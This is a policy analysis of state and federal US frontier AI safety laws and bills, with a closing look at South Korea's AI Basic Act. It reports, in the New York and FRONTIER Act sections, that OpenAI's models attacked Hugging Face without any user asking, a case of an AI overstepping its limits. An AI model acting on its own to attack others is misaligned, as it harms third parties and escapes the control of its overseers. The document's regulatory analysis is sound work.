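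Most companies would gain little by staying below the law's thresholds. Keeping revenue under $500 million would mean turning away customers to avoid some paperwork and a modest penalty, and a company can't escape by splitting itself up, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the total. For a developer competing at the frontier, the performance lost by using less compute may outweigh the savings on compliance. A company slightly behind the leaders has more reason to stay below the compute threshold, since it could give up a few percent of its training compute and have no duties under the law.

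The incentive to avoid coverage would grow if California made the duties heavier without changing whom they cover. A developer gains little by avoiding a transparency report but could gain a great deal by avoiding independent tests at every stage of development. The November recommendations would remove much of this incentive by applying the state's baseline standards to all AI companies, but smaller developers would then bear some of the costs that the legislature tried to spare them.

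## New York and Illinois: the same thresholds, different duties

New York and Illinois have adopted California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, but they require more of developers that exceed them. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and has set up an office that can write further rules. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois audits start a year later.

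### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a similar bill. The RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's output. Developers had to write a safety protocol and review it every year, and they could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI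 safety and transparency bill*.

The bill also defined safety incidents broadly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers would have had to report the theft of a model's parameters, a critical failure of their controls, unauthorised use of a model, or a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". An event had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not need to have hurt anyone.

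Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed on condition that lawmakers would amend it. On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendment, which replaced the original text with one that largely follows SB 53. It removed the release ban, the cost test, the clause on distilled models and the broad definition of incidents, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

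Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about the release ban and the incident definition, since companies and courts could disagree over what counts as an unreasonable risk or a critical failure. It doesn't explain the lower penalties, because limits of $10 million and $1 million are equally specific. Hochul also wanted to align the law with California's, which caps penalties at $1 million.

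Lobbying probably mattered too. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The center also writes that New York first passed an audit requirement and then removed it, but the summaries by Willkie and IAPP mention only an annual review.

The switch from cost to revenue brought some companies into the upper tier and took others out. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At the price Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated during the debate on SB 1047, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the compute costs:

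1.2 × $70 million = $84 million

The June bill would have exempted that model, but the final law puts the company in its upper tier. The June bill would have imposed every duty on a startup that spends $150 million on compute for one model and has $100 million in sales, whereas the final law imposes only the lighter ones.

New York dropped the clause on distilled models, which leaves a more worrying gap. A company can use an expensive model's output to train a small one with many of the same abilities. If that training takes less than 10^26 operations, the small model is probably not a frontier model under any of the three state laws. The clause would have covered some smaller models, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out such models.

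California officials said the hack of Hugging Face did not meet their reporting threshold, and New York now uses the same narrower definition of incidents. The June text would probably have covered the hack, because OpenAI's models attacked another company without any user asking them to.

### What New York still does differently

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Anthropic thought the same deadline too short when SB 1047 proposed it, but New York's first report needs only the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, and the developer can amend it later. The narrow definition of incidents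 is a bigger weakness. New York will receive incident reports sooner than California, but it is no more entitled than California to reports of near misses.

Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT can write rules to implement the law and can consider new reporting or publication requirements. The statute gives three examples: information gathered after an incident, plans for sharing information, and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. DIGIT could therefore ask for the kind of evidence that California's law does not require developers to provide after an incident. It probably lacks the power to add an audit requirement or a release ban. It can't change the thresholds, which are set in the statute, but it must publish annual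 reports from 2028 and can use them to recommend changes.

DIGIT also has some influence over what the frameworks contain. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic on the statute's list. Precise promises are legally riskier for companies than vague ones, so a regulator that can issue rules on what "in detail" means may get better frameworks than one that can only publish advice.

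Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to identify themselves. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement names the developer's owners, offices and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Private companies list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, while public companies list only owners of 50 percent or more. DIGIT will publish the names of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see if an obvious candidate is missing.

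The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier. For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

New York's law has no whistleblower section. It also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

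Preparations for enforcement began late. In September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). James had chosen the unit's leader but was still hiring the rest of its staff. With so few staff, the state may gain from working with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

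### What Illinois requires, and when

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The scope and substance of the three state laws are very similar apart from the audit, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. The main differences are these:

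| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
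| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the safety framework and audit duties until 1 January 2028. Disclosure statements, incident reports and whistleblower protections start in 2027. Lawyers disagree about when developers must start publishing transparency reports with each new model. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028, but the statute sets no such date for these reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and the audit as starting in 2028.

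A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California's SB 53 does. Illinois's main whistleblower section covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, but the legislature amended the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

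### The annual audit

California and New York both require a developer to follow its own framework, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way of finding out whether the developer has done so. Audits are meant to solve this problem. Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires audits of this kind, according to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

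The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists.

For an audit to count as independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest its staff have and how it manages conflicts. Developers may still change auditors every year until they find a lenient one, and an auditor may take a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract with the developer would count as a financial interest.

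The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, truthful statements and redactions. Because that section requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, the auditor must check what the developer did as well as what it published. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of public documents. For security, the developer may require auditors to read the documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

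In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law entitles officials who request the report only to a redacted version. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request the full report. The Illinois attorney general may be able to obtain the full report in an investigation, since the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

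The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company that promises very little and keeps that promise should pass. The audit would be more useful in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could see OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy. The auditor would still have to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant, and the attorney general or a court could later disagree.

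### Whether auditors and standards exist

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to TechSpective (2026). The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports. After Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and the group Secure AI raised concerns, lawmakers clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

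Opponents mainly objected that nobody was ready to do the audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) complains that there are no licensing requirements, certification criteria or widely recognised oversight standards for such auditors. The statute tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase is familiar from financial auditing, which has such standards, but AI safety mostly lacks them.

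How serious this is depends on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor does not need an agreed science of AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the right committee saw the results before release, or whether the published summary matches the internal one. Judging whether safeguards were "sufficient" is much harder if the framework does not define that word. Two competent auditors could then reach opposite conclusions, and in that case the critics are right to worry about subjective judgements. The audit may also give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

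The most detailed account of what a good audit would involve comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a legal requirement for audits. But the paper is frank about what auditors can't yet do. It sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much confidence they justify:

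- At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The authors recommend this soon for the leading developers.
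- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Auditors can therefore audit a frontier developer at level 1, but not at the two higher levels. The Illinois law does not specify which level it requires. The right to unredacted documents and the review of internal controls suggest level 2, but an auditor who read the paperwork and accepted the company's test results might also satisfy the law.

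Brundage and colleagues would go further than Illinois. They want auditors to have access to models' internal workings, training processes and staff, in proportion to the level of the audit. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. The proposals include standard contracts to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and experiments with other ways to pay for audits. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a non-profit body could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that without high standards, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

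They also think a yearly report is too slow on its own, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with continuous automated monitoring. Under the Illinois schedule, a company could release several models between audits. The statute also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

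The shortage of auditors seems less of an obstacle than the shortage of standards. Only companies past both thresholds need an audit, so a few capable teams could probably handle the first round. METR has already reviewed confidential material from Anthropic and criticised the company's risk report, which is harder than much of what Illinois requires. Waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits could take a long time, because few firms will train auditors for a service that no one has to buy. Illinois gave these firms 18 months to prepare. California's new laws on independent reviewers and AI auditors may supply some of the missing infrastructure, although Illinois does not require its auditors to be certified.

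A thorough audit will have effects outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. If a company uses one framework everywhere, officials in California and New York can also read the published audit of it, and they could use any breach it describes as a lead for their own cases.

Illinois will also let developers comply with a future federal standard instead of its own rules, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent and requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

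## The US federal government: from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 bills

Illinois has offered to defer to a federal standard, but none exists yet. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it, and his administration then put more effort into stopping state laws than into writing a federal one. In 2026, the hacking ability of a new Anthropic model revived interest in federal testing, and members of Congress have since proposed rules that are stricter in places than any state's.

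### Executive Order 14110 and the origin of 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and set interim thresholds until the department did so:

- 10^26 operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for training a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
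- a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of connected machines in one data centre

The cluster figure is a speed, unlike the other two. It corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at full speed would take less than 12 days to reach the training threshold:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Developers above a training threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the parameters from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, though the order did not directly oblige them to run the tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not require anyone to publish this information. It therefore mainly imposed a duty of transparency towards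 the government.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess industries important to national defence. He therefore didn't need a vote in Congress. But the power he used let him only gather information, not license or ban models, and his successor could cancel the order without Congress. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule.

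The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26 operations. The most likely explanation is that the number was just above what existing models had used. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold would therefore apply to the next generation of models without burdening anyone who had already released one. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's records to reach it, came out a month after Trump revoked the order, although developers planning such models had to report before then.

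The order's main compute threshold remained in use after the order ended. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credits the order with inspiring the high compute thresholds in US bills. California, New York and Illinois wrote the order's figure into law, although the Commerce Department was supposed to replace it. They did not copy the order's biological threshold, which was a thousand times lower and crudely addressed Newsom's later objection that small, specialised models may be dangerous too. No state law now has an equivalent.

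### The turn to preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but a president can do so only when carrying out powers that Congress has granted.

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their rules and created no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

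The administration then tried other means. CSIS describes three steps:

- The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfered with its work.
- An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous AI laws".
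- In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

The December order did not repeal any state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later, and Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws the following summer. Lawsuits and funding threats may still deter other states, but the White House needs Congress to remove the existing laws. Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 bills would impose federal duties in exchange for displacing state laws.

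### Claude Mythos Preview and voluntary testing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Both abilities matter to a government that has to defend its own networks, and Anthropic had decided by itself who would get the model.

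The White House responded by considering, for the first time under Trump, a form of government review before models are released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models with major security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that Trump signed in early June was much weaker. It lets companies choose whether to give the government access to their models before release.

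The testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's group of AI researchers. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can therefore test models from most of the leading US developers for abilities that bear on national security. But participation is voluntary, and the government gains no right to stop a release if the results are alarming. The arrangement is also mainly meant to inform officials, so it provides for evaluation more than transparency.

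On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Claude Fable, a related Anthropic model. Within the same two weeks, the administration had also declined to make testing compulsory. A developer can calculate in advance whether it will pass 10^26 operations, but it can hardly predict a directive like this one, which gives companies, as well as safety advocates, a reason to want a statute.

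### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and as a large frontier developer if they had more than $500 million. A company with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue would have no duties under the draft, whereas the state laws give it the lighter set.

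Under the draft, frontier developers would publish a transparency report with each new model and report incidents within 15 days. Large developers would also write, publish and follow a safety framework. These duties are close to those in California's SB 53, but the draft's audits go well beyond any state law. Twice a year, an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI would check a large developer's compliance and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A company that kept its promises could still fail if it had promised too little, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises.

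To judge adequacy, the auditor would use a test of costs and benefits. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. On the simplest reading, this means multiplying probability by harm. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and might contribute to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion:

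1 percent chance: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes

3 percent chance: 0.03 × $1 trillion = $30 billion, so it fails

Nobody can currently tell a 1 percent chance of such an event from a 3 percent chance. The test also lets a more useful model carry more risk, even if the benefits go to its customers and the risk falls on everyone else. But it sets an outside standard, which the state laws lack, and CAISI's licensing rules could make it more precise.

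CAISI would be the regulator, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year for three years. The draft gives it two roles that are hard to reconcile. Under the section establishing CAISI, governments could not use information that a company shares with it under that section to regulate the activity the information concerns. That would encourage companies to be candid, but the same section tells CAISI to refer problems found in audits for enforcement.

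In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws that cover a model once it is in use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize". State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

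Preemption and the framework, reporting and audit duties would all end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Audits would start up to a year after enactment, so they would run for only about two years. But the shared deadline is fair to the states, because they would not remain barred from acting after the federal duties had lapsed.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of the June draft into formal legislation. The sponsors' text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The sponsors plainly mean 10^26, the figure in Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

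The bill has three tiers, and it sorts developers by what they spend on AI as well as by what they earn:

| Tier | Test, counting affiliates over the past 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Also a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risks from internal use |
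| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Spending is a sensible addition. A company that earned $80 million over three years while spending $4 billion on AI would be in California's lower tier but would count as large under the bill. A company with $600 million in sales last year and $700 million in AI spending over three years would be in California's upper tier but only in the bill's lowest. The bill still misses a laboratory that spends $4 billion and sells nothing, which stays in the lowest tier because a large developer must meet both conditions.

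A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers. The minimum requirements answer the complaint that SB 53 lists topics without setting a standard for any of them. The compliance audit for large developers follows the Illinois law almost word for word, and registration resembles New York's. Only the very largest developers would be assessed on whether their safeguards are adequate, using the same cost-benefit test as in June.

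That assessment becomes mandatory a year after the Under Secretary licenses a verifier with room for new clients, so a shortage of verifiers could postpone the duty indefinitely. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms would accept the job if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also removes a reason to be thorough, which the threat of losing the licence would have to replace.

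**Incidents.** Developers would have to report stolen parameters or a loss of control even if no one was hurt. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which California officials considered outside SB 53's reporting rule, would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The June draft also included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. That provision was wisely dropped, because read literally it could cover every time a user tricks a model past its safeguards.

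The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million. The penalty applies to all frontier developers, including those that California cannot fine under SB 53.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect before the Secretary had made a full finding and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, but a court could not normally review the order at that stage. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

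This goes much further than a transparency duty. It resembles the release ban in SB 1047, except that an official would decide model by model and would have to show that the danger was imminent. That test might cover a model that a terrorist group could use within weeks but not one whose risks grow slowly as more people adopt it.

The section would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not rule out another directive like the one of 12 June, because an official could cite a different danger.

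#### What states could no longer do

The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its preemption would be permanent. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside those three subjects. Their survival matters because the bill, unlike the June draft, has no whistleblower section. The word "new" could also lead to litigation, since a state could argue that a duty matching a federal one is not new.

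The larger problem is that the bill's duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while its preemption of state rules covers developers of any AI model. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, the federal duties would not cover it, and a state could not require its developer to publish a risk assessment or report an incident. California's AB 1, which would cover more companies, would face the same preemption.

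The regulator could not close the gap either. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but, unlike the European Commission, may only raise them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, but those are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

### The Senate draft

Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) outlined it for Reuters on 11 September, citing aides and a lobbyist. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

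The proposal would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The proposal would bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

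A duty of care revives the central idea of SB 1047. It has the same advantage of covering careless conduct, which truthful reporting alone would not address. Its weakness is that a company learns what counted as reasonable care only when an official or a court decides. Transparency duties would still be useful, because officials need a record of what the company knew and did.

The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities". The negotiators had published no text by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it is unclear whether compute, test results or an official's judgement would determine which models qualify. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists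 at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons.

By early September, disagreement over how far to go had reappeared (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cruz had already cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess. At the end of September, he and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any session would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

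### The three proposals compared

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; revenue above $50 million, then $500 million | 10^26 operations; then revenue and AI spending | "Most advanced capabilities"; no published test |
| Duties | Reports; framework and licensed audits twice a year for large developers | Reports; framework and yearly audits for large developers; continuing assessment for the very largest | Duty of care; perhaps government testing |
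| Regulator | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Probably the Commerce Department |
| Power to stop a model | None in the frontier duties | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block unsafe releases |
| Preemption | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Laws on certain severe risks |
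| Last reported step | Released for comment on 4 June | Sent to two House committees on 23 July | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House sent it to the committees. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act is still the best guide to what a bipartisan federal law might contain, because it has a full text and three sponsors from each party.

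### One national standard, or room for states to experiment

Supporters of a national standard argue that AI development crosses state lines and affects national security, so one set of rules should govern it. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". A single regulator could also bring together scarce experts, compare incidents across companies, and use classified weapons knowledge that no state government has. OpenAI made much the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024.

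The current patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome. The three laws share their thresholds and most of their definitions. A company can meet all three laws' reporting deadlines by reporting most incidents within 72 hours and, as California requires, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The argument that a patchwork burdens developers is stronger as a forecast. CSIS counts hundreds of state AI bills on all subjects, and Michigan and Massachusetts are considering frontier laws of their own. If California adopts its government's November proposals for baseline standards and emergency shutdowns, developers could face real conflicts, such as one state ordering a halt while another state and the federal government see no reason for one.

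Opponents object mainly to the terms on which federal law would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". He called preemption a "generational mistake" because states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The 2025 moratorium failed that test completely. The FRONTIER Act passes it for the largest developers, whose federal duties would be heavier than their current duties under state law, but fails it for developers below 10^26 operations.

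CSIS argues for letting states experiment, calling them "laboratories of democracy". It says the most demanding proposals failed, more modest ones became law, and Congress can learn from both. The federal texts support this, since they borrow California's definitions, New York's registration scheme and Illinois's audit. But so far Congress has learned which rules a legislature will pass, and whether those rules work is mostly unknown. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027 and the Illinois audits a year later, so a preemption law passed soon would end the experiment before it produced results.

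Waiting for those results also has a downside, because state officials can't test a model against classified information, and a small state office would struggle to order a halt at a company the size of OpenAI or Google. A national law could supply those powers without stopping the states from asking for more disclosure. Congress could make the federal duties a minimum, or preempt state rules only for developers that the federal law covers.

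If Congress insists on preempting more than that, the June draft's three-year limit is the better model. Legislators would have to decide again once the first audits were in, and if they could not agree, states could resume regulating. Under the FRONTIER Act, a deadlock in Congress would leave the thresholds unchanged or let the Under Secretary raise them, and the states would have no way to respond.

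## South Korea, Britain and China: three other signatories

South Korea already has a national frontier law, while the US Congress is still debating one. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, has promised a law since 2024 but has not passed it. China regulates AI services mainly by their influence on the public, regardless of how much compute went into their models.

### South Korea: three conditions at once

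South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns support for industry, labels on AI-generated content, and AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices. Article 32 covers the most powerful systems. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) links Article 32 to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul summit and, in part, California's vetoed SB 1047. Park is a law professor and a member of the presidential council that wants the Act amended.

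Article 32 itself mentions only training compute and leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds two more conditions. A system must meet all three, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

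Unlike the European Commission, the Korean government cannot add a dangerous model below the compute threshold of 10^26 without changing the decree. A model above the threshold can stop being covered by the law once its technology is no longer the most advanced. The third condition is partly circular, because a developer has to judge how dangerous its system is to find out whether it must assess the danger. The law has no revenue test, so a startup with a qualifying system has the same duties as Google.

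When Park wrote in spring 2026, no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but a few American ones probably had. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and warns that such figures are speculative. The leading American models of late 2026 almost certainly use the most advanced technology, and their developers' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons make it hard to deny that they meet the third condition. Several are therefore probably covered, although neither Park nor 김 names a model that the government has confirmed as covered.

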